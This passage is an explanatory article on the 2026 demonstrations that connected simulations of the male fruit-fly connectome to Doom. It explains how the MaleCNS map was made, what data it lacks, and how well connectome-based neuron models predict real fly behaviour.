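# The Simulated Fruit Fly Brain That Played Doom

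## What happened, and the ideas needed to follow it

In September 2026 several software developers connected computer simulations of a fruit fly's nervous system to video games, including the 1993 shooter *Doom*, and let the simulated neurons work the controls. The simulations are based on the full wiring diagram of one adult male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published on 3 September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus led the decade-long project, with Google Research among the partners. The diagram, named MaleCNS v1.0, covers 166,700 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections (the latter figure is from Google's announcement, *A connectomics milestone*, by Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Janelia offers the data for download under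 a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, so hobbyists could work from the same files as neuroscientists.

On 4 September, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student in computer science at Georgia Tech, posted a fly in the game *Minecraft* whose movements came from simulated neurons. The post drew millions of views within a day (Ferreira, 2026, *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*). Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, followed with *Doom* on 6 September. Gizmodo (2026) reproduced his post: "Each Doom frame stimulates sensory neurons. Neural activity is mapped to game controls." Whenever the player took damage, the program also stimulated PPL101, a pair of neurons, one on each side of the brain, that release the signalling chemical dopamine. Wormuth intended this as reinforcement, or feedback from which the simulated brain might learn. "Will the fly learn to survive?" he asked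 (TechSpot, 2026). Some days later, a PC Gamer writer watched the live broadcast, found the fly on round 6385 and judged it "not very good" (excerpted in Slashdot, 2026, *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom*).

It was easier to tell whether the fly would survive than whether its brain was playing at all. Wormuth's program contains the fly's wiring, but also a good deal of software unrelated to flies, and either could be causing the figure on the screen to move.

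### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, by the neuroscientist Mineault (2026), gives the usual simplified picture. A neuron adds up its inputs until the total reaches a threshold, then sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, down its output fibre. At the end of the fibre, the spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another neuron, and slightly changes that neuron's voltage. The change is towards the second neuron's threshold if the synapse is excitatory and away from it if the synapse is inhibitory.

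Whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends largely on the chemical that the sending neuron releases. In insects, acetylcholine is the main excitatory transmitter and GABA the main inhibitory one, according to a reference dataset listed on Ecosyste.ms. Glutamate can do either, depending on the receiving neuron's receptors. This complicates simulating a brain from electron microscope images, which show synapses in fine detail but very little of their chemistry.

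The fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, is the small fly that gathers around ripe bananas. It breeds fast and costs almost nothing to keep, and research on it has contributed to several Nobel Prizes, mostly through genetics. Its brain is also easier to map because it is small and looks much the same from one fly to the next. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, far too many for any present mapping method. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the project, reports 11,710 cell types that researchers can identify across animals. According to Mineault, wiring accounts for much of what a fly's brain does, while learning has a larger share in the mammalian cortex.

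That is a reason to expect more from a map of a fly's brain than from a map of a mouse's, but not obviously a reason to expect it to be any good at *Doom*. Evolution shaped these circuits for flying, feeding and courting, and nothing in them corresponds to firing a shotgun. Whoever connects the simulated brain to the game has to decide which of the fly's neurons a monster should excite.

### A map written as numbers

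Neuroscientists call such a map a connectome. Mathematically, it is a directed graph in which each point is a neuron and each arrow is labeled with the number of synapses from one neuron to another. Mineault describes the standard way to store it, as a matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. For example, an invented nervous system could have four neurons. The first responds to light, the second relays signals, the third is inhibitory (it suppresses the neurons it connects to), and the fourth drives a muscle.

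| | from 1 (light) | from 2 (relay) | from 3 (brake) | from 4 (muscle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 (light) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to 2 (relay) | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| to 3 (brake) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| to 4 (muscle) | 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Here, $A_{42} = 20$ because the relay neuron makes 20 synapses onto the muscle neuron, and $A_{24} = 0$ because the muscle neuron makes none in return. "Directed" means that connections are one-way in this sense. A signed version of the matrix would put minus signs on the 4 and the 8, since the brake neuron is inhibitory. The real matrix has 166,700 rows and 166,700 columns, or nearly 28 billion cells, and fewer than one in 200 of them can be nonzero.

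Suppose a flash of light makes neuron 1 spike, and every synapse delivers one unit of input. The relay neuron receives 12 units and the brake neuron receives 5. If a neuron needs 10 units to fire, the relay fires, the muscle neuron receives 20 units and the muscle twitches. The brake neuron gets 3 more units from the relay, but that brings it to only 8, so it doesn't fire. If a neuron needs 15 units to fire, the relay doesn't fire and the muscle doesn't move.

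The table is identical in both cases and does not include thresholds. As Mineault points out, a real connectome also lacks the exact strength of a synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of each cell. Anyone who wants to run the network has to get these from somewhere else or guess.

### Map, simulation, emulation

A connectome is a data file and computes nothing. Jakob Macke, who helped to build an earlier model of the fly's visual system, told Michigan Public (2024) that it "tells you how information could flow from A to B". Much of the coverage in September 2026 missed this distinction. Ferreira wrote of "the simulated brain, known as a connectome", and Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, described a fully mapped neural network as in essence "a complex computational engine ready to be programmed".

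A simulation is a program that adds rules to the map and calculates, instant by instant, which neurons fire. The usual rules are those of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model cell that sums its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Neuroscientists disagree about how much such a simulation can reveal. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* sets out the sceptics' position that knowing every connection in a brain would not be enough to understand how it turns electrical signals into behaviour. But in a series of recent models built on connectomes, structure does seem to reveal something about function. Sebastian Seung of Princeton, one of the scientists behind FlyWire (the connectome of a female fly's brain, published in 2024), sees those models as the start of a new field.

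A whole-brain emulation must meet a much stricter standard than a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a system that matches the original's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or say there was none.

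Zanichelli and colleagues also propose that a model counts as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. A simulation of all 166,700 neurons meets this threshold. But neuron count is only one of seven properties on which they grade a model's biological detail. The others are the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types, the realism of each neuron, the resolution in time, plasticity (whether connections change with experience) and neuromodulation (the slower chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave). A model that reached their minimum on all seven would still be only a candidate, because faithfulness to the living brain is measured separately.

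Even "simulation" is too strong a word for the *Doom* program under this strict definition, because nobody has measured what a living fly's brain would do with the same input. Programmers often use the word more loosely to mean any model that runs, and the program is a simulation in that sense.

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* suggests a practical test for a simulation of a whole animal. When poked or exposed to light, the simulated worm should react as the real worm would, and it should keep doing so over time without its errors accumulating. No one has shown anything close to this for the game-playing flies, and Mineault's summary for alarmed readers was that "we have not uploaded flies".

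### What goes in and what comes out

A parking sensor turns the distance between a reversing car and a wall into beeps, which get faster as the car gets closer. The pedals and gearbox turn the driver's foot movements into movements of the car, and each movement of the car changes the beeps the driver hears next. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop.

The simulated flies have the same parts. The input mapping, which corresponds to the sensor, is the developer's rule for turning game images or events into stimulation of chosen neurons. The output mapping, which corresponds to the pedals, is the rule for turning neural activity into key presses or body movements. Developers can write an output mapping by hand or have a learning algorithm adjust it until the results look good.

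Now suppose the car has an automatic brake that stops it half a metre from the wall whatever the driver does. It will stop just as neatly with a brick on the accelerator as with a careful driver, and a person watching from the pavement cannot tell the difference. Most of the argument about the *Doom* fly is about whether its software contains something like that brake.

Sometimes the developer says which parts are hand-written. *A real fly brain* is a simulator that runs in a web browser. The user presses a key, a neuron fires, the activity spreads along the mapped connections, and an animated fly walks. The developer writes in the introduction, "The cascade is real; the leg rhythm it drives is hand-written". Trained mappings are harder to judge by eye. Mineault looked for the source code of the September demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could find do not show a full loop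 from sensation to movement. Some train a very flexible decision rule on top of the simulated neurons, and he argues that the connectome is irrelevant in those cases. A flexible enough rule can learn to play decently using almost any active network.

### Why *Doom*, and what "running" it means

*Doom* was a predictable choice because it is easy to adapt to new machines. Id Software, a small American studio, wrote the game on expensive NeXT workstations and moved it to ordinary PCs before releasing it in 1993, so its code was portable from the start. The company published the source code on 23 December 1997, and a fan released the first adapted version the same day, according to Digital Trends' *Can it run Doom?* The original needed only a 25-megahertz processor and 4 megabytes of memory. A hobbyist who got it working on a discarded payment terminal told Digital Trends that the game requires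 little more than some memory for drawing its picture, very basic inputs, and a way to compile code written in the programming language C.

Fans have since put *Doom* on devices including a treadmill and a French pharmacy sign, according to The Star's *Doom* (2025), a reprinted New York Times feature. Hackaday's *What Game Should Replace Doom As The Meme Port Of Choice?* (2025) attributes the appeal to the game being demanding enough to make running it a challenge, but light enough to make it possible. The point is to show command of the device, and hardly anyone wants to play on the result. When a hacker known as Sick.Codes put *Doom* on the display of a John Deere tractor in 2022, it proved that an outsider could run any software at all on a machine the manufacturer had locked.

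"Can it run *Doom*?" is therefore a question about whether a device can execute the game's code, work out where the monsters are and draw the picture. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* applied the phrase to the fly, with a headline in which engineers "immediately make it run Doom". Conventional software actually runs the game, and the fly brain's simulated neurons take the human player's place, receiving pictures and supplying key presses.

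Other projects show the difference between running Doom and playing it. In *Neural Doom*, artificial neural networks don't play the game but run it in place of a conventional computer, carrying out the processor's instructions one at a time. A single frame took nearly six million instructions and 102 minutes, and the output matched a conventional computer's bit for bit. In the experiment that PC Gamer's *A petri dish of human neurons has learned to play Doom* covered in March 2026, living cells took the player's role, as the simulated fly neurons do, and their character often died.

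A device either runs *Doom* or it doesn't, but playing the game is a matter of degree. Even a program that pressed keys at random would wander about, bump into walls, fire its gun and occasionally hit something, so footage of a fly brain "playing" means little without a comparison that shows what it plays better than.

### Evidence that bears on the question

Experiments on living flies can show whether a simulation built on the connectome responds as a real fly does, at least to simple stimuli such as sugar, but not how a fly would handle *Doom*. The first resource for assessing the *Doom* result is the developers' source code, which shows exactly what enters and leaves the simulated neurons, and whether some rule in the surrounding software could produce the behaviour without them.

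The code shows which parts of the system could be producing the score, but measuring how much each contributes takes an experiment. A tester can silence the simulated brain or replace it with a different network, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the score falls. If it does, the network contributes something, though any network of that size might do the same. To find out whether the fly's own wiring matters, researchers scramble the connections and compare the scrambled brain with the original. They use a procedure called degree-preserving rewiring, which keeps the number of incoming and outgoing connections the same for each neuron.

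Nobody can tell from a score whether a simulated fly feels anything when the program stimulates PPL101. The answer depends on what feeling requires, which philosophers and scientists dispute, and on how many of those requirements this kind of model meets.

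## How the male fly's nervous system was mapped

The fly wiring in the *Doom* program comes from a single male that researchers dissected when it was five days old. They had dissected hundreds like it, each time trying to remove the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, in one piece. The neck between the two is thin and tears easily. The team X-rayed 44 of the specimens in detail and kept the best one, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a paper later published in the journal *Cell*.

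### From tissue to images

Brain tissue scatters electrons so weakly that an electron microscope would show very little of it without staining. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern et al., 2025), which maps one of the same fly's optic lobes (the regions behind the eyes that process vision), describes how the team prepared the tissue. They soaked it in compounds of osmium, uranium and lead, heavy metals that darken membranes and synapses in the images. They then replaced the water with alcohol at temperatures down to −25 °C and set the specimen in epoxy resin.

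A heated diamond knife cut the resin block into 66 slabs, 35 of brain and 31 of nerve cord, each 20 micrometres thick. Janelia had used the same method before to map half a female brain. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* explains that larger blocks develop flaws during imaging, and that several microscopes can image separate slabs at the same time.

Inside the microscope, an electron beam scans the exposed face of a slab, a beam of gallium ions shaves off the next 8 nanometres, and the cycle repeats. Seven machines did this for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each a cube 8 nanometres across. At one byte per voxel, that is 160 terabytes for an object about the size of a poppy seed. The ion beam destroys the tissue as it goes, so nobody can rescan a badly imaged spot.

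Software then aligned the images within each slab and corrected for layers that were thicker or thinner than intended. Joining the slabs was harder, because cutting distorts the surfaces and every nerve fibre has to line up with its continuation in the next slab. Algorithms located the cut surfaces and warped neighbouring slabs to fit, and people corrected errors by hand. The neck had survived the dissection, but the team later cut through it so that they could slice the brain and the cord in different directions. The two faces met at an angle of about 25 degrees, and new code bent the images near the join until they matched.

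### Tracing the neurons

The result was a huge grey 3D image with no boundaries marked between neurons. Google's software made the first attempt at separating them, using what Januszewski and Jain call flood-filling networks. Each network starts at one point in the image and spreads outwards to every point it classifies as part of the same object. Another neural network sorted the material into classes such as cell bodies, muscle, air tubes and glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), so that only pieces of neuron would be joined.

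Tracing software can wrongly fuse two neurons into one or break a neuron into pieces, typically where a branch gets very thin. According to Nern and colleagues, the team deliberately tolerated some fused neurons. Most human effort goes into reattaching pieces, so settings that automatically join more pieces save work overall, provided people can quickly separate the few neurons fused by mistake.

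Twenty-nine trained proofreaders worked on these mistakes over three years. They reattached stray cell bodies, separated fused neurons, traced the main branches, then worked through the loose fragments in order of how many synapses each contained. For many fragments, the software proposed a join and the proofreader clicked yes or no. About a tenth of these tasks were duplicates that went to several people as a check. In the optic lobe, the typical proofreader disagreed with the majority less than 1% of the time, though the majority could also be wrong. Neuroanatomists from Janelia and Cambridge examined every neuron at the end.

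AI traced most of the length of most neurons, but people had to correct the result to make it usable. The whole effort took about 44 person-years. A newer program, AutoProof, learned from the proofreaders' earlier decisions and made some 200,000 more joins that no person checked individually. Berg and colleagues estimate that about 3% of these joins are wrong and that the program saved four person-years of work.

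About 84.6 million fragments remain unattached, nearly all of them tiny. The list of neurons is much closer to complete, since 98.9% of the neuronal nuclei the software detected belong to a proofread neuron. Some of the eye's light-sensing cells are missing because they lay at the damaged edge of the sample.

### Finding synapses, transmitters and cell types

At a fly synapse, one sending site usually faces several receiving sites. The sending site contains a T-shaped structure, called a "T-bar", that shows up well in the images. The team trained one neural network to detect T-bars and another to find the receiving partners. They trained and tested both networks on synapses that people had labelled by hand in small cubes of tissue. When the first detector missed many synapses in the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system, the team labelled more examples from there and trained a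 new one.

The networks found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites. Average precision was 0.82 and recall 0.81, so roughly 18% of the detections are false and 19% of the real synapses are missing. Neurons joined by dozens of synapses will still show up as connected, but a recorded connection of only one or two synapses may be false.

The figure of 125 million synapses is much lower than 312 million because a synapse is useful in a wiring diagram only if both of its neurons are known, which is true of 40.1% of them. For most of the others, the sending neuron is known but the receiving end is on one of the loose fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. A neuron in a simulation built from this map therefore receives, on average, well under half of the synapses it had in the fly. A modeller can't fully correct for this by scaling everything up, because the losses are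 not quite even. The share of known synapses was 52.7% in the optic lobe that Nern and colleagues mapped, and it is also relatively high in the mushroom body, where the fly learns to associate smells with reward or punishment.

Another network predicted which chemical each neuron releases by examining a small cube of image around each T-bar and scoring seven candidate transmitters. It was trained on cell types whose transmitters were already known from laboratory experiments. Each neuron was labeled with the transmitter predicted most often across its sending sites. Neurons with fewer than 50 sending sites or low-confidence predictions were labeled "unclear". In the column that Berg and colleagues recommend for most uses, every neuron predicted to release serotonin or octopamine is also labeled "unclear", because there were too few confirmed examples to check those predictions against.

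The last step was to sort the neurons into types. Software compared their shapes and connection partners, both within this fly and with earlier maps, and experts reviewed the groupings. In all, 97.5% of the neurons matched a type in an earlier map. The type names let a programmer find PPL101 among the 166,700 neurons.

### Versions and dates

The October 2025 preprint gives 166,691 neurons and 11,691 types, while the *Cell* paper gives 166,700 and 11,710. An earlier abstract of *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* gave 166,696 neurons. The data changed slightly between the preprint and the paper. According to HHMI Janelia's *Release notes*, version 0.9 came out on 5 October 2025 and version 1.0 on 8 June 2026, with only minor proofreading changes and refined annotations. The *Cell* neuron count may also be rounded.

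None of the data was new in September 2026, when the publicity came. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced on 6 October 2025 that the data were free to use, and FlyWire's *What's New* records that its online browser added them before the end of that year. By the time the *Cell* paper came out on 3 September, version 1.0 had been public for almost three months and version 0.9 for eleven. As far as the data were concerned, someone could have built a *Doom* fly in June, or even the previous autumn.

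### What "first complete" means

Of the synapses detected in the adult male fly's brain and nerve cord, 40.1% were assigned at both ends, so UKRI, the British funding agency, overstated the result when it announced in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* that scientists had mapped "every connection". UKRI's claim that the map is the first of a full central nervous system with brain and cord intact also needs qualifying, because Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) had published a joined brain and cord from a female fly in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* on 8 June, the same day that version 1.0 of the male data appeared.

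| | FlyWire | Bates and colleagues | MaleCNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the fly | female | female | male |
| Coverage | brain | brain and nerve cord | brain and nerve cord |
| Neurons | 139,255 | 155,916 | 166,700 |
| Synapses with both neurons identified | about 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Proofreading, in person-years | about 33 | about 39 | about 44 |
| Journal publication | October 2024 | June 2026 | September 2026 |

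The FlyWire column comes from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), in which Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues found about 130 million synapses and could place 54.5 million of them between identified neurons. The percentages are only roughly comparable, since each project used its own synapse detector. FlyWire also exists in several versions, so papers that give a lower neuron count may be using the same fly. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, for example, analysed an earlier snapshot with 127,978 neurons. Most of the neurons missing from that snapshot were light-sensing cells.

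MaleCNS is the first map of a male fly's brain. It is also the first map of a fly's brain and nerve cord in one piece that its makers consider finished, meaning that people have proofread and labelled essentially every neuron. The cord is the more important addition for simulating behaviour because it contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings. In FlyWire, the pathways towards those neurons stop at the neck.

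### What the scientists wanted it for

Berg and colleagues built the map to find out how male and female brains differ. Male flies sing to females by vibrating a wing, chase them, and lunge at rivals. Researchers had previously traced the circuits behind such behaviour a few cell types at a time. With a full male map and the existing female ones, they could compare every neuron in the brain.

Most cell types are shared between the sexes. In the *Cell* paper, Berg and colleagues count 8,069 types that look the same in both sexes, 138 that differ in form or number, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females. MRC LMB puts the sex-specific and differing neurons at just under 5% of the male brain and under 3% of the female brain. Because these neurons have many partners, 12% of male neurons and 4% of female neurons show differences in wiring. The preprint gave 18% and 8%. The wiring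 estimate depends on which differences in synapse count are accepted as real, which is probably why it changed much more than the neuron count.

The differences between the sexes are mostly in the parts of the brain that combine information and select actions, while the neurons that sense the world and move the body are nearly the same. One of the preprint's examples is vpoEN, a neuron that responds to courtship song. In females, it drives a neuron that opens the vaginal plate to allow mating. Males lack that second neuron, and their vpoEN connects to one of the P1 neurons, which promote courtship and aggression. The comparison was weaker in the nerve cord because no finished female map existed. *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* has since compared the female cord from Bates and colleagues with an earlier male one, adding 190 female-specific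 and 205 male-specific cell types.

The fly's sex probably matters little in the parts of the nervous system that receive images from *Doom* and send out movement commands, but it could matter more in the parts between them.

Three other papers, on vision, taste and the male-specific circuits, appeared with the main one. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that visual processing involves more than half of the cell types, and quotes Inês de Haan Vicente, who co-wrote the taste study, calling its circuit diagram a "hypothesis-generation tool". Berg and colleagues likewise write that experiments must confirm what the wiring suggests, but they are encouraged by recent brain-scale simulations and expect such models to help decide which experiments to run.

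### The files

HHMI Janelia's *Download the dataset* offers everything from raw images to finished tables. A simulation can start from three files. The connection table (1.1 gigabytes) lists pairs of segments and the number of synapses between them. Some segments are loose fragments, which the programmer has to filter out to leave only real neurons. The annotation file (13 megabytes) gives each neuron's type, broad class and side of the body, and a third file (42 megabytes) gives its predicted neurotransmitter.

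After filtering, the preprint's version of the network has 25.6 million connections, averaging about five synapses each. Many are weak, and Berg and colleagues found that weak connections are often missing from another fly or even from the other side of the same brain. When they compared the sexes, they ignored any connection in the male with fewer than eight synapses. Applying a cutoff to the downloaded data produces a noticeably different network from keeping every connection.

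Larger files give the position of every synapse (12.7 gigabytes), the synapses' pairings (6.8 gigabytes) and the transmitter scores for each sending site (2.7 gigabytes). Three-dimensional skeletons of the neurons are also available, but a simulation needs them only if it models the neurons' shape.

### What the map leaves out

These files lack at least seven things that a simulation needs.

- The strength of each synapse. The table has counts, and Dorkenwald and colleagues expect a connection with more synapses to be stronger, other things being equal. But a simulation has to convert "12 synapses" into a change in voltage. If the conversion is too generous, activity can spread through the whole network, and if it is too stingy, signals die out before they reach a muscle.

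- Each neuron's electrical properties, such as its threshold and how quickly it loses charge. These decide when it fires. Berg and colleagues mention a cell type, LHPV6q1, that fires spontaneously at different rates in males and females although its wiring shows no difference. Some large fly neurons also have branches that work semi-independently, so treating each one as a single unit can be wrong from the start.

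- Receptors. The files predict what the sending neuron releases but not which receptors the receiving neuron has, and a simulation needs both to settle whether a connection excites or inhibits. Dorkenwald and colleagues treat glutamate as inhibitory throughout, which is reasonable as a rule, but each exception turns an accelerator into a brake. They also assume that each neuron releases only one transmitter, and they note that some fly neurons release more.

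- Neuromodulators, which include dopamine, serotonin, octopamine and many small proteins. They can spread beyond a single synapse and act for minutes or longer, so that a hungry fly and a full one react differently to the same smell. The map identifies some of the neurons that release them, but not how much they release, how far it travels or which cells respond. A simulation without this information has no principled way to represent hunger, sleepiness or arousal.

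- Electrical synapses, which are channels that pass current directly from one neuron to another. They have no T-bar for the detectors to find, and Dorkenwald and colleagues say that identifying them will take images of higher resolution. Two neurons that look unconnected in the table may in fact be tightly coupled, and a simulation will then miss a fast route between them.

- Activity. The fly was dead when the imaging began, and the images contain no record of which neurons had been firing. A simulation has to start in some state and needs some level of background firing, and the map supplies neither. Nor does it contain recordings against which to check the simulated activity.

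- Changes through learning. The map is a snapshot of one fly at five days old. Whatever that fly had learned may have left traces in its wiring, but the rules by which experience strengthens or weakens a connection are not in the files. Without such a rule the connections in a simulation stay fixed, and stimulating PPL101 can make other neurons fire but cannot teach the network anything that lasts into the next round.

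## How a wiring diagram becomes a simulation, and how well it predicts real flies

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) supplied the numbers missing from a connectome in about the simplest way possible. They gave every neuron identical properties, took nearly all the values from earlier fly research, and tuned only one themselves. Their model, which Mineault files under "YOLO sims", covers 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of a female fly's brain. Later simulations of the whole fly brain commonly start from its equations.

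### The model neuron

Two quantities describe neuron $i$ at any moment: its voltage $v_i$ and the synaptic input $g_i$ acting on it, both in millivolts. They change according to

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

The voltage always moves towards a target, the resting level plus the current input. It covers roughly a twentieth of the remaining distance each millisecond. The input fades faster, losing about a fifth of its size each millisecond. If no more input arrives, the voltage sinks back to rest, which is the leak in "leaky integrate-and-fire".

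When the voltage passes the threshold, the neuron spikes. Its voltage returns to rest, its input drops to zero, and for a short refractory period it cannot respond to anything. After a delay, the spike reaches the neurons downstream, and the input of each one jumps:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = W \times s_j \times A_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the synapse count from the connectome matrix, $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and $W$ is the same for every synapse.

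| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, $V_{\text{rest}}$ | −52 mV |
| Threshold | −45 mV |
| Voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
| Membrane time constant, $T$ (2 µF/cm² × 10 kΩ cm²) | 20 ms |
| Decay time of synaptic input, $\tau$ | 5 ms |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms |
| Delay from spike to effect | 1.8 ms |
| Weight of one synapse, $W$ | 0.275 mV |

This kind of model treats neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others, including dopamine neurons, as excitatory. Stimulating the dopamine neuron PPL101 therefore only sends ordinary excitation to the neurons it connects to, unless the developer adds other effects.

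Shiu and colleagues tuned $W$ so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a feeding motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

### A worked example

Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B through 30 excitatory synapses, and B is at rest. One spike from A adds 30 × 0.275 = 8.25 mV to B's input. B is only 7 mV below its threshold, so one spike might seem to be enough. It isn't, because the 8.25 mV is a pull on the voltage rather than a rise in it, and the pull fades before the voltage has gone far. Solving the two equations gives B's rise above rest, $t$ milliseconds after the input arrives:

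$$\Delta v(t) = \frac{8.25}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right) \text{ mV}$$

This peaks at 1.3 mV after about 9 ms, less than a fifth of the way to the threshold.

The effects of several spikes add up. Five spikes arriving together, from five neurons with 30 synapses each, would lift B by 6.5 mV, and six would lift it by 7.8 mV, so B needs six to fire. Six spikes from a single neuron, 2.5 ms apart, are also just enough, with a peak of 7.2 mV. At 200 spikes a second, B needs nine. At a steady 100 a second, B never fires, however long A keeps firing, because the leak balances the input at about 4 mV above rest.

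A single spike can fire a resting neuron only if the connection has about 162 synapses. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 160 for the same equations run on another fly's wiring. The average connection in the male connectome has about five synapses, so 33 such connections would have to be active at the same moment to fire the neuron. The model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on $W$ and on how many active neurons converge on the same target. In the example above, B would need five simultaneous spikes if $W$ were 30% higher and eight if it were 30% lower.

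### Tests on taste and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar sticks out its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. The FlyWire brain map includes the whole circuit from the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9, and earlier experiments had identified many of the circuit's parts.

Shiu and colleagues made the simulated sugar neurons fire at random times, at a chosen average rate, and recorded which other neurons fired. In this test, the best known of the whole-brain model, only 45 of the 127,400 neurons responded to the weakest signal and 455 to the strongest, so nearly all of the brain stayed silent. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which moved the model onto a chip designed for spiking networks, used a similar taste experiment partly because the activity stays within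 a few hundred neurons.

MN9 also fired, but this is a weak test of the model, because the group had tuned $W$ to make it fire. The firing does depend on the wiring, though. When the group shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in 1 of 100 runs instead of all of them.

The real tests concern the neurons in between. Many of these tests used optogenetics, in which researchers genetically modify flies so that light switches a chosen type of neuron on or off. The group then watched whether the proboscis moved, and also compared the model with results from earlier experiments.

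| Prediction | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types that respond to sugar in flies also respond in the model | 10 | 10 |
| Activating one of those ten types makes MN9 fire | 10 | 8 |
| Silencing one of the five types that flies need for sugar feeding cuts MN9's firing by more than 20% | 5 | 3 |
| Activating a cell type from the feeding region does, or does not, lift the rostrum | 106 | 101 |
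| Two further cell types respond to water | 2 | 2 |
| Silencing a cell type does, or does not, weaken the response to water | 11 | 9 |

Two of the misses have likely explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, although Phantom is inhibitory. It probably suppresses another inhibitory neuron that normally holds the feeding circuit back. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The other miss involves Usnea, which matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. When the group disabled, only in Usnea, a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides (small signalling proteins), the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea's effect on feeding depends on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

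The most impressive result concerns taste neurons called Ir94e. Earlier work had linked them to an attraction to low salt, but nobody had described their role in feeding. The model predicted from the wiring that they would suppress MN9, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons do. Experiments in living flies supported both the direction and the relative strength of this effect. Activating either group of neurons reduced proboscis extension towards weak sugar, but only the bitter-sensing neurons stopped flies from consuming strong sugar.

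The group also tested the model on a second circuit, for antennal grooming, which they had not used for tuning. Two sets of sensory neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses. The simulation predicted that only the first set would activate aBN1, although one would expect both to do so from the synapse counts alone. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, confirmed the prediction in flies. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second set, an explanation the group left for others to test.

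### What the 91% counts

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could check agreed with results from living flies. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the same figure. Most of the predictions are about single cell types, such as whether one responds to a taste or whether switching it on moves the proboscis. The simulation had no body, so it produced no movements to compare with a fly's.

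The screen of 106 cell types probably accounts for about two thirds of the predictions. Only 14 of those cell types affected the proboscis in real flies, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model scored 95%, finding 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, which is clearly better than always answering "no" but less impressive than the percentage suggests. Its accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84%, which is a fairer summary of how it does when the answer isn't nearly always "no".

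The 95% figure has also been repeated without its context. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* carries an announcement by Eon Systems, a company that connected the model to a simulated walking fly, saying that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The figure probably comes from the screen, where 101 of 106 predictions were correct. If so, "motor behavior" refers to a fly lifting one segment of its proboscis when light activates one type of neuron.

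The 91% accuracy does not depend on very precise settings. Lowering or raising $W$ by 30%, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced it to 85% or 88%. Changing the strength of inhibition relative to excitation by half left it at 88% or 89%. Treating glutamate as excitatory made the model worse than these changes did. Bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed MN9, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

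### Reruns with other settings and another fly

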